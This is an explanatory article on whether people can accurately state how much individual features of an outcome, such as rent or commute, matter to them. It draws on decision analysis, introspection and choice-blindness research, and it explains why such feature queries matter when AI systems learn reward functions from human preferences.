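# Can people reliably say which individual features of an outcome they care about?

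## What it means to ask about one feature at a time

A feature is one describable aspect of an outcome, such as the rent of a flat or the length of a chatbot's answer (psychologists often call it an attribute). A feature query is a question about one feature rather than the whole outcome. Surveys, product tests and some AI systems use feature queries. Psychologists have tested since about 1970 whether people can answer them accurately. Developers who want machines to learn human preferences now ask them too, so the accuracy of the answers also matters in AI.

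Someone choosing between two flats may find that they differ in rent, commute and size. One flat's levels on these features might be £900 a month, 40 minutes and 48 square metres. To compare features measured in different units, decision analysts convert the levels to a common scale. In this example, rent scores from 0 at £1,300 to 10 at £800, commute from 0 at an hour to 10 at ten minutes, and size from 0 at 40 square metres to 10 at 80. Each feature also has a weight, which determines how much a given change in that feature raises or lowers the flat's overall value.

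| Feature | Weight | Flat A | Score | Flat B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.5 | £900 | 8 | £1,100 | 4 |
| Commute | 0.3 | 40 min | 4 | 20 min | 8 |
| Size | 0.2 | 48 m² | 2 | 60 m² | 5 |

The value of a flat is then the weighted sum u = w1v1 + w2v2 + w3v3, where each w is a weight and each v a score. Flat A comes to 4.0 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 5.6 and flat B to 2.0 + 2.4 + 1.0 = 5.4, so this person should take A. If a tenth of the total weight moves from rent to commute, B comes to 5.8 and A to 5.2, so small errors in the weights can change which flat comes out ahead when the options are close.

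Adding up the values of separate features makes sense only under preferential independence, which means that a person's preferences among the levels of one feature do not depend on the levels of the others. Hardly anyone does this arithmetic when looking for a flat. The psychologist Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), borrowed the term "paramorphic" for such formulas because they can reproduce a person's judgements without describing the mental process behind them.

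### Kinds of feature query

The easiest question to answer about a single feature is probably which direction is better, such as whether someone would rather pay more rent or less. Dawes reviewed research comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas and concluded that people are good at picking the features that matter and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the outcome being predicted, but bad at combining them. In one of the studies, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' codings did predict survival. Predicting survival is different from reporting a preference, so the finding applies to preferences only by analogy. The preferred direction can also change along the scale, as when a buyer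 wants a house that is neither cramped nor enormous.

*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses a question similar to the direction question. Users see two states of the world and pick the one in which a named feature is better respected. Their answers give information about the scores v but don't determine the weights w.

The answer to "How important is rent to you?" depends on the range of rents being compared. If every flat on the market costs between £1,000 and £1,050, rent should hardly affect the choice, however much the person cares about money in general. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, distinguishes an importance weight, which reflects how much a feature matters compared with other features, from a swing weight, which reflects how much the step from its worst to its best level matters. Confusing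 the two can lead to a poor choice. In Monat's worked example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If that $200 difference is stretched over a full 0-to-10 scale and the weight stays at 0.7, the cheapest car wins easily, although the most expensive one beats it on fuel economy, performance and style.

People seem to answer the importance question without much regard to range. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking for weights and found that direct importance ratings did not respond to the range on offer. Monat reports the results on an index where 0 means that people don't adjust a weight at all when the range changes and 1 means that they adjust it exactly as much as the change requires. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-off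 questions between 0.63 and 0.78. Monat prefers to read this as a sign that people hold fairly stable weights relative to the best and worst they can imagine, rather than as a sign that the ratings are bad answers. On that reading, analysts should build their scales around those extremes.

Besides the range, a question about importance can leave unclear which dimension of importance is meant. Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007), in *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, reviewed the ten most common methods of measuring importance and found a lack of validity among them. They attributed this partly to the methods measuring different dimensions of importance. Methods aimed at the same dimension agreed better. So a respondent who gives different answers to two importance questions may have been judging a different dimension each time.

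A trade-off question removes some of this vagueness by naming amounts. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. The flat-hunter's weights make a pound of monthly rent worth 0.01 points and a minute of commuting worth 0.06, so a commute ten minutes shorter is worth £60 a month. Few people could produce that number unaided, and Keeney lists twelve common mistakes people make when they try to make such trade-offs.

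Questions about cause concern which feature decided a choice already made. In the flat example, rent decided it, because rent put A ahead by 2 points while commute and size together favoured B by only 1.8. If flat B's rent were £950, B would win and commute would contribute most to the difference, although rent would still have the largest weight. Someone could therefore name rent as the most important feature and commute as the decisive one without contradicting themselves.

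The last kind of question is about permission, such as whether the landlord may replace the bath with a shower. A tenant might agree because they don't care about baths, or they might love baths but expect a lower rent in return. A yes alone therefore doesn't establish how much weight the tenant gives to having a bath, or the direction of their preference. An AI agent that asks which features it may change is asking about side effects, which are changes to the world that are not part of its assigned goal.

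### How to test an answer

Nobody can look up a person's true weights, so researchers test answers indirectly. They distinguish stated weights, which people report, from revealed weights, which a statistical model recovers from people's choices or ratings. Self-insight is the degree to which the two match. (Some researchers compare more than weights: *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) sets people's accounts of how they chose against the whole decision process that a model infers from their choices.)

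Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) ran several such tests in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*. In the first study, people saw 14 sets of three imaginary homes and picked one from each set. The homes varied in six features, including commute, size and mortgage. The participants then divided 100 percent among the features according to how much each had counted in the choices they had just made. Cash and Oppenheimer deliberately distinguished this from what the participants now thought important. The model estimated how much each person valued every level of every feature. The revealed weight of a feature is the gap in value between its best and worst level, divided by the sum of those gaps over all features. With only three features, rent, commute and size, gaps of 5, 3 and 2 would give revealed weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent.

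The simplest test is to ask people again. A day or two later, 239 of the participants repeated the whole exercise with new homes, and their stated weights correlated with their earlier ones at 0.76 on average (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). People can repeat the same mistake, so a stable answer may still be wrong.

Checking people's stated weights against their choices is a harder test. The correlation between the stated weights and those revealed by choices averaged 0.54 in the first session and 0.53 in the second, which is far above chance but not close to perfect.

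Predicting new choices matters most to anyone who wants to act on the answers. The weights people stated in the first session predicted 81.5 percent of their choices in the second, compared with 83.6 percent for weights inferred from their first-session choices and a third for random guessing. This small gap is among the better evidence that people know their own weights well enough for practical use. But for both forecasts, Cash and Oppenheimer took each person's ranking of the levels within a feature from the statistical model, so the predictions from stated weights relied partly on that model. Predictions can also be accurate when the weights are wrong. Dawes describes a formula that gave equal weight to three facts about applicants to graduate school. It correlated at 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, against 0.38 for a formula with statistically optimal weights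 and 0.19 for the admissions committee. Someone who knows only whether each feature counts for or against an outcome may already predict quite well.

An answer can also be tested by whether it leads to a satisfying choice. In another study, Cash and Oppenheimer had 220 people choose among three songs from descriptions of features such as tempo and length, then played them the songs. Only 40 percent gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen. People with more self-insight were not significantly more likely to choose their favourite, but among those who chose a different song, people with more self-insight tended to choose one they rated closer to their favourite. The correlation was weak, about 0.2, and the study plan did not include analysing this group alone, although the result held when everyone was included.

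### Choices as a yardstick

Two of these tests assume that choices show what people care about, and check statements against them. The same experiment gives a reason to be cautious about that assumption, because revealed weights correlated at only 0.47 from one session to the next, compared with 0.76 for stated weights. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that the correlation for revealed weights would have been 0.75 if everyone had chosen in the second session exactly as their first-session values implied. Most of the instability therefore came from how people chose, not from the method of measurement.

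Fourteen choices are also too few to estimate six weights precisely. In a follow-up on homes, jobs, colleges and dating partners, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people with perfect self-insight, who always chose by their stated weights. Even their stated and revealed weights correlated at only 0.59 to 0.65, compared with averages of 0.48 to 0.51 for real participants. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore much closer to the attainable maximum than it looks. Real people still fell short on a more sensitive measure, how often their stated and revealed weights favored different options. This happened in 14 to 17 percent of the tasks for real people and 6 to 7 percent for simulated ones.

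People may also make choices that they themselves consider mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) offered 110 people, mostly students, six rules for choosing between money lotteries on their behalf. One rule was consistency, meaning that someone who picks one lottery over another will always do so. About 85 percent wanted this rule, and 46 percent of them later broke it. When the experimenters showed people conflicts between the rules they had endorsed and the choices they had made, people changed their choices in 47 percent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 percent. They left most of the remaining conflicts unresolved.

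Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, have since narrowed that result. They reanalysed the original data and repeated the experiment for one rule with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow such rules, but found that they treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six, and consistency is not one of them. That leaves open whether people regret their inconsistent choices. Either way, someone who picks one option today and the other tomorrow will have different revealed weights on the two days.

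Inattention produces a similar gap between the weight people say they give a feature and the weight their choices reveal. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats each choice as a measurement of the judgement a person would reach after considering everything relevant, limited by what the person notices when choosing. On that view, the gap could mean that the person lacks self-insight, or that they described their considered view correctly but overlooked the feature while choosing.

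### Why AI developers ask

An AI system that plans or learns usually needs a reward function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. Reward functions are hard to write by hand, and copying human behaviour may not produce what people want. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) cite their earlier work, in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they do but actually wanted a more defensive one. So developers often learn the reward function from comparisons. A person sees two outcomes, such as two ways of overtaking or two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. The program starts with many candidate sets of weights for the reward function. After each choice, it raises the probability of the sets that give the chosen outcome a higher score and lowers the probability of the rest.

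People sometimes pick the outcome they value less, so the program treats a pick as evidence rather than proof of what they prefer. In the usual model, the probability of choosing A over B is exp(βu_A) / (exp(βu_A) + exp(βu_B)), where u_A and u_B are the values the person places on A and B, and β is how reliably they pick the one they value more. If flat A is worth 5.6 to them and flat B is worth 5.4, they pick A 55 percent of the time when β is 1 and 88 percent of the time when β is 10.

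The drawback of a comparison is that it yields at most a single yes or no. If the flat-hunter picks B, the choice doesn't show whether the shorter commute or the extra space was the reason, and the program may need many more pairs to find out. Basu and colleagues therefore added a feature query, which asks the user which feature was most responsible for the preference. Developers also ask about individual features because users may not mention all the ones that matter to them. Research that Keeney co-authored found that people facing real decisions leave out some of their own objectives because they don't think broadly enough about the range of objectives or deeply enough within it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The demonstrations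 then give a misleading picture of how much that distance matters. To correct this, the robot names the neglected feature and asks the user to compare two movements that differ in it.

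## When a question about one feature has a definite answer

Someone can know their own tastes perfectly and still be unable to answer a feature query, because the right answer may depend on a feature the question doesn't mention. Suppose a diner's enjoyment of a meal depends on the dish and the wine as follows.

| Dish | With white wine | With red wine |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 4 |
| Meat | 5 | 9 |

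Averaged over the two dishes, white scores 7.5 points and red 6.5. If a waiter asks which wine the diner prefers, "white" is a reasonable answer, but with meat, white scores 4 points lower than red. The averages also depend on how often each dish is served. If three dinners in ten are fish, red averages 7.5 and white 6.5, so "red" becomes the better answer even though the diner's tastes haven't changed.

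### Preferential independence

The waiter's question has no single answer because the diner's preference between wines is not preferentially independent of the dish. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, state the condition formally. Split the features into a group X and the remaining features Y. X is preferentially independent of Y if, for any levels x1 and x2 of X and any levels y1 and y2 of Y,

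x1y1 ≽ x2y1 if and only if x1y2 ≽ x2y2,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". If X is the wine and Y the dish, white beats red when the dish is fish and loses when it is meat, so the condition fails. Rent would usually pass, since almost everyone prefers a lower rent whatever the size of the flat.

When a single feature meets this condition, a question about which direction is better has one answer, as long as the asker and the answerer both take it to mean "all else being equal". Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table is better than any square one.

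Knowing which direction someone prefers on each feature doesn't determine how they would trade one feature for another. A renter who prefers low rent and a short commute will like a cheap flat near work best and an expensive distant one least, but could still prefer either a cheap distant flat or an expensive near one. We can ask about that trade-off without mentioning the flat's other features only if the answer doesn't depend on them. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, calls this condition preferential independence for pairs. Two features can each be preferentially independent separately but not as a pair. For example, a tenant may always want a lower rent and a shorter commute, but be willing to pay more for the shorter commute if the flat has no parking space.

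### Conditional questions

The waiter can fix the problem by asking which wine the diner would like with fish and which with meat. Boutilier and colleagues built a method around such questions, called the conditional preference network or CP-net. For each feature, the user first names the other features that can change their preference about it, called its parents. The user then ranks the feature's levels once for every combination of the parents' levels, all else being equal. In one of the researchers' examples, someone choosing evening dress always prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones, but prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. This person has to rank the shirt colors four times, once for each combination of jacket and trousers.

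If every feature has two levels, the user must answer 2^k questions about a feature that depends on k others. Ten such features make 1,024 possible outcomes, but ten questions are enough if no feature depends on any other, and at most 40 are needed if each depends on no more than two others. A single feature that depends on all the other nine needs 512. Conditional questions are therefore practical only when there are few dependencies. The user also has to know what the dependencies are, which itself takes some self-insight.

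Even a full set of conditional answers may not identify the best outcome. The diner prefers fish to meat with white wine (10 against 5) and meat to fish with red (9 against 4), so the better choice for each feature depends on the other. The conditional answers show that fish with white and meat with red each beat any meal that differs from them in one feature, but not which of the two is better, because they differ in both. Boutilier and colleagues discuss one remedy, merging the features into one, but here that means asking about whole meals rather than about individual features.

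### When separate scores can be added

The weighted sum for the flats in the previous section assumes not only that each feature has a stable direction but also that the features are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest. Economists and psychologists developed the theory behind such sums in the early 1960s, according to Bouyssou and Pirlot in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*. The central result, which Smith and Dyer (2021) give in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, is that with three or more features, an additive formula that ranks all outcomes correctly exists if and only if the features are mutually preferentially independent. (With two features, additivity needs a further condition on trade-offs.) Under mutual independence, every trade-off question between two features has an answer that doesn't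 depend on the other features. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, treat such questions as the essence of choosing between conflicting objectives when the outcomes are certain.

That still doesn't make it safe to ask people to rate one feature by itself. In an example from Smith and Dyer, a person values a life by multiplying its quality q (1 is perfect health) by the square root of its length in years and by a term for consumption. The features are mutually preferentially independent because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that ranks lives in the same order.

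An analyst now asks the person which quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer is 0.6. But the additive formula requires the level for which the person would give up as many years to rise from 0.2 to that level as to rise from that level to 1, and that is about 0.45. Starting from 50 years, this person would give up 40 for either change. An analyst who builds a weighted sum from answers like 0.6 may rank lives in the wrong order.

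The answer of 0.6 misleads because the value of better health depends on how long the life is. Under this person's formula, going from 0.6 to 1 adds five times as much value to 25 years of life as to one year. Rating a feature on its own requires what Smith and Dyer call difference independence, meaning that an improvement in the feature is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. They point out that analysts rely on this condition all the time, often without mentioning it. Pricing each feature separately in money also relies on it, because that method assumes people would pay the same for an improvement however much money they have.

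Keeney describes a way to allow for some interactions between features without asking many more questions. It has two conditions. The way a person trades off one feature against each of the others must not depend on the levels of the remaining features, and their preferences among gambles on that one feature must not depend on the levels of the others. The formula must then be either a sum or a particular kind of product, and the person's answers determine which.

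The analyst asks how good an outcome would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, with one feature at its best level and all the others at their worst, and repeats this for each feature. If the scores add up to 1, the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its features. If there are only two features and each scores 0.3, having both at their best is worth 1, which is 0.4 more than the sum, so each makes the other more valuable. Neither formula can represent the diner's preferences, because in both a better level of a feature always improves the outcome.

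A more flexible formula requires more answers. In one application Keeney reports, twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings from the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the fuel that would remain. The formula needed a scale for each of the three features and eight constants. The researchers compared its predictions with the pilots' choices in 40 pairs of situations and considered the results satisfactory. Feature queries can therefore still be useful when features interact, provided the questions allow for the interactions.

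Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) make the additive assumption openly in their AI paper *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, where they treat a mushroom's value as a weighted sum of its features. Their program asks people which of two mushrooms they prefer, and also which one's size or colour they prefer. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball but have no separate preferences about the bounciness, colour or size of balls.

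### Why a weight needs a range

Even when additivity holds, a question about a feature's importance needs to specify the range over which the feature varies, because the range can greatly change its weight. Suppose a dollar of monthly rent is worth 0.01 points to a renter, and the difference between the longest and shortest commutes on offer is worth 4 points. If rents vary by $100, that range is worth 1 point, and rent carries 1/(1 + 4) = 20 percent of the weight. If rents vary by $1,000, the range is worth 10 points, and rent carries 10/(10 + 4), or about 71 percent.

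The renter cares equally about money in both markets and would consider the better commute worth $400 a month in either. Only the range has changed. Even so, Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts who don't know the mathematical theory set weights by importance alone.

The standard remedy is to ask for swing weights. The renter imagines a flat with the worst level of every feature and picks the one feature they would most like to move to its best level. That change scores 100, and the renter rates the other changes against it. With a $1,000 range, the drop in rent scores 100 and the better commute 40, so rent gets 71 percent of the total weight (100/140). With a $100 range, the commute scores 100 and the drop in rent 25, so rent gets 20 percent (25/125). The method works only if people take the range into account. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute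 Utility Measurements* found that people tend to adjust their weights less than the theory requires.

Swing weighting doesn't solve the diner's problem. Switching from red wine to white adds 6 points with fish and subtracts 4 with meat, so even a precisely described change has no single weight unless the question specifies the dish.

### Evidence that weights shift

Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, tested whether real preferences meet these conditions, using a decision that many people were about to face. In autumn 2020, before the United States had authorised a COVID-19 vaccine, 104 students rated how likely they would be to take each of 119 hypothetical vaccines. The vaccines varied in price ($20, $400 or $10,000), risk (from sore arms to heart attacks) and effectiveness (between 10 and 50 percent of people exposed to the virus would still fall ill). Each description gave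 one, two or all three of these features.

For 88 of the 104 students, a given change in price altered the ratings more when price was the only information they had than when they also knew the risk and effectiveness. The same was true of risk for 86 students and of effectiveness for 87. If people simply added up the features, each feature would have had the same effect in both cases. A query that shows people one feature in isolation can therefore make that feature seem more influential than it would be in a full description.

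An averaging formula with constant relative weights can explain that result, because each new piece of information dilutes the others. But Birnbaum rejected constant weights too. When one feature was bad, the others made less difference, so a risky vaccine got low ratings almost regardless of its price. A formula that moves weight from a vaccine's best feature to its worst fitted better. In the average ratings, effectiveness had a relative weight of 0.17 when it was the vaccine's best feature, 0.38 when it was in the middle and 0.59 when it was the worst. The individual estimates went in this direction for 83 of the 104 students. A student would have needed to give at least three numbers to report the weight of effectiveness accurately.

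This result may reflect the rating scale rather than the students' preferences. The students may have combined the features with constant weights, while the scale stretched the differences at the favourable end. Similarly, in Smith and Dyer's health example, an interaction in the values disappears after a change of scale that keeps the ranking the same. The vaccine ratings alone can't rule out this explanation, but Birnbaum cites earlier experiments designed to test it.

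In one of those experiments, people judged how much more likeable one person was than another. They judged the difference between "loyal and understanding" and "loyal and obnoxious" to be about twice as large as the difference between "malicious and understanding" and "malicious and obnoxious", although "obnoxious" replaces "understanding" in both pairs. The strongest evidence comes from gambles, where a change of scale can't explain a reversal of preference. Suppose one gamble has equal chances of paying $2, $40 or $44, and another has equal chances of paying $2, $10 or $98. Birnbaum's formula predicts that people will prefer the first, but will switch to the second if $108 replaces the $2 in both. This would violate independence, because the prize that changes is the same in both gambles. Birnbaum counts more than 40 studies that found similar reversals.

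He also lists seven other kinds of judgement in which a bad feature reduces the influence of the rest, including judgements of people's morality, intentions to use public buses and the prices buyers would pay for used cars. He chose these cases to show a common pattern, so we can't use the list to estimate what share of everyday preferences are additive. It does suggest that the vaccine result wasn't peculiar to vaccines.

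The weights can also depend on the person's role. When people judged what a buyer should pay for a used car, low estimates of its value counted for more than high ones. When they judged what a seller should accept, the pattern reversed in all 11 tests. A question about how much a feature matters may therefore need to specify whether the respondent is getting the thing or giving it up.

### When additive formulas work anyway

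A formula can be wrong about how people combine features and still predict their judgements well. Dawes reports an experiment in which the researchers gave ellipses a value based on their size, eccentricity and greyness. The value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the scores on the three features, so it consisted entirely of interactions. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three scores correlated with it at 0.97.

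The sum works because a higher score on any feature always raises the value. If every score is 1 or 2, raising one of them from 1 to 2 adds 2 points when the other two are both 1 and 4 points when they are both 2. The feature has no constant weight, but i + j + k still ranks every ellipse correctly in this small case. Dawes calls a relationship conditionally monotone when each feature can be scaled so that more of it predicts a better outcome, whatever the levels of the other features.

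When that condition holds and the signs are right, the sizes of the weights may hardly matter. In another study that Dawes describes, 80 psychology students at the University of Illinois used ten facts about each of 90 first-year graduate students to predict their grades. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average. Formulas with random weights of the correct sign averaged 0.51, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.60.

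The diner's preferences fail the condition. The additive formula that best fits the four meals scores white wine 7.5 and red wine 6.5 with either dish, and its predictions correlate with the real values at only 0.20. Changing the feature helps far more than adjusting the weights. A formula based only on whether the wine suits the dish correlates with the values at 0.98, and the question "Do you want a wine that suits the dish?" has a definite answer.

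Even when every feature has a clear direction, the weights matter more if good levels of one feature tend to come with bad levels of another. Dawes notes that if two standardised features X and Y are uncorrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, so swapping the weights changes the ranking fairly little. He adds that this seems to hold as long as the features aren't negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the correlation between the totals falls to 0.5, and at −0.8 it falls to zero.

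Serious options often involve trade-offs. Keeney points out that once someone has discarded every option that another one beats on every objective, doing better on one objective means doing worse on another. A renter comparing a cheap distant flat with an expensive central one therefore needs more accurate weights than a university sorting a large pool of applicants.

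## Experiments with hidden influences and swapped choices

A feature can affect someone's choices without that person knowing how much. To test how well people know their own reasons, psychologists have secretly interfered with their choices and then asked them to explain what they chose. In some experiments they changed an influence on the choice, such as the order of the options. In others they let people choose freely, then secretly swapped the chosen option for the rejected one.

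### Influences that people deny

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected the classic examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

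Since the stockings were identical, the chosen pair can't have had a finer knit. But the example is very different from a typical feature query. Nobody would list position on a table as a feature of stockings, and something has to decide a choice among identical pairs. Position might do that but make no difference when one pair is visibly better. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that people may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish.

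The shoppers' reasons may have been true but incomplete. Suppose the last pair felt smoother to a shopper because they had just handled three others, and they picked it because it felt smoother. "It felt smoother" correctly describes how they decided, while position explains why it felt that way. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article, similarly argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. But even a true reason may not help predict what the shopper would choose if the stockings were rearranged, because a different pair might then feel smoother.

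Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found something similar with online shopping. In *First Impressions*, they asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend. After seeing the product description, some read an AI-written summary of customer reviews and then actual reviews, while others read the reviews first. Whichever of these came first anchored people's opinions, and only the reviews could displace an existing anchor. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, although the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may underestimate the summaries' influence, but people who call a source helpful aren't necessarily saying that it changed their minds.

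Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies involved features that people do cite as reasons. Half the participants watched an interview in which a college teacher with a European accent was warm and enthusiastic, and half watched one in which the same man was rigid and distrustful. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most people who saw the warm version found these three features attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Their overall impression had evidently affected how they judged the features, but participants denied this. Those who saw the cold version claimed instead that the features had lowered their opinion of the teacher.

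People also report influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed the average rating of the extract's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it increased the impact.

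These studies can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### From groups to individuals

Most of this evidence compares averages, which makes it hard to infer what any one person knows. In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, then name examples of things such as detergents. Learning pairs like "ocean–moon" doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, instead giving reasons like "My mother uses Tide".

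If 10 percent of students would have given the intended answer without learning the pairs, then about half of those who gave it after learning them would have given it anyway. So a student who said he chose his answer because his mother used that detergent may have been right. We can tell from the figures that the pairs influenced some students, but not which ones.

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causality in a way that denied participants the information they needed. An experimenter can compare students who learned the pairs with students who didn't, but each student has experienced only one condition and has to guess what would have happened in the other. Guessing wrong about that is a much smaller failing than not knowing one's own mind. The objection is weaker for the stocking experiment, where the stockings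 did not differ in quality.

### Shared theories about causes

Nisbett and Wilson thought people can answer fluently about things they can't observe because they judge which causes would be plausible rather than looking inward. They base these judgments on theories they share with others in their culture. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may only have worked out why people in general enjoy parties.

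This explanation makes two predictions. Reports should be accurate when the real cause is also the plausible one, and outsiders who know only the bare facts should do just as well. Nisbett and his colleague Bellows tested both. They asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. Different versions of the file varied five factors:

- whether the applicant was physically attractive
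- whether she had excellent academic credentials
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

The women then rated the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy for clients' problems and flexibility, and reported how much the factors had affected each rating. Observers who hadn't read the file estimated how such facts would affect their ratings. The researchers averaged the answers for each factor and compared that average with the factor's actual effect, which was the difference in average ratings between women who had received that information and women who hadn't.

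| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that credentials should count and spilled coffee shouldn't. Their reports on the other three ratings were almost unrelated to the actual effects. Observers' guesses were about as accurate as participants' reports on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

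Each correlation is based on only five factors, so it has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Participants may therefore have been much more accurate than the three low figures suggest. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They also argued that several of Nisbett's studies used inappropriate statistical tests. In *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) criticised the comparison with observers, arguing that similarity between the two groups confounds the test of whether participants have access.

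Averaging also hides any knowledge people have of how they differ from one another. Suppose attractiveness raises liking by two points for half the participants and not at all for the other half, and everyone reports their own effect correctly. The average report is one point, so an observer who guesses one point matches the group average but is wrong about every individual. To test whether people know more about themselves than observers do, researchers need each person to judge many cases. They can then compare both the person's report and an observer's guess with that person's choices, as later experiments did.

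Nisbett and Wilson's theory is also more favourable to ordinary feature queries than its reputation suggests. They expected people to report an influence accurately when it is noticeable and plausible and there are few plausible alternatives. Rent and commuting time are noticeable and plausible reasons for choosing a flat. But if people's answers come from shared theories about why people make choices, they will be most accurate for people with typical tastes, whose answers a developer could have guessed. People with unusual tastes, who are the most useful to ask, would have no special advantage in explaining their own choices.

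### Swapped photographs

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article had not led to an experimental research programme. They tried to remedy this by studying choice blindness, people's failure to notice that the option they are justifying isn't the one they chose.

In the original experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. After the participant pointed, the experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid the hidden card across and covered the original with a sleeve. The participant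 then picked up the photograph of the face they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

After excluding two people who saw through the trick because it was performed clumsily, the researchers had 354 swaps to analyse. Participants noticed 46 of them at the time, or 13 percent. Those with unlimited viewing time noticed more than those given two or five seconds, but even with the less similar pairs, they noticed no more than 27 percent.

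The explanations for swapped choices were as long, detailed and confident as those for real ones. Some mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. That feature can't have caused the choice, so we can say that a particular person's reason is wrong, which we couldn't do in the word-pair study. The philosophers Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) note that people usually describe the finding as showing that someone can sincerely give articulate reasons for a choice they didn't make.

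Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had actually chosen, such as a smile when the woman now in front of them looked solemn. Most explanations were too general to trace to either face. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell which explanations of unswapped choices were made up, since a false reason and a true one may both fit the same photograph. They mention a "radical" reading, that people usually make up their reasons and truthful ones need special proof. The similarity in style between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices doesn't establish that, because people may describe any photograph in their hand in much the same way, whether or not they remember why they chose as they did.

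The stakes were also low, and the researchers had roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness, so many participants may not have had a strong preference. Overall, participants didn't detect significantly more swaps when the faces were less similar, but faces can look different and still be about equally attractive.

Johansson and colleagues have since found choice blindness with things people can taste and smell. At a supermarket stall, they secretly switched jams and teas after shoppers had chosen between them. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, report that shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Shoppers noticed fewer than half even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

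Moral and political opinions might seem harder to swap, because people often have firm views before the experiment begins. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested this in 2012 with a survey that reversed some of people's answers. According to Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, participants noticed between 33 and 50 percent of the reversals at the time, and some defended the opposite of their stated position on contested issues. That is well above the 13 percent for faces, as one would expect if firmer preferences offer some protection, but it still leaves half or more of the reversals unchallenged. (Accepting a false choice can also change what people choose later, so an undetected swap may create a preference as well as a mistaken explanation.)

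### Not noticing, or not saying so

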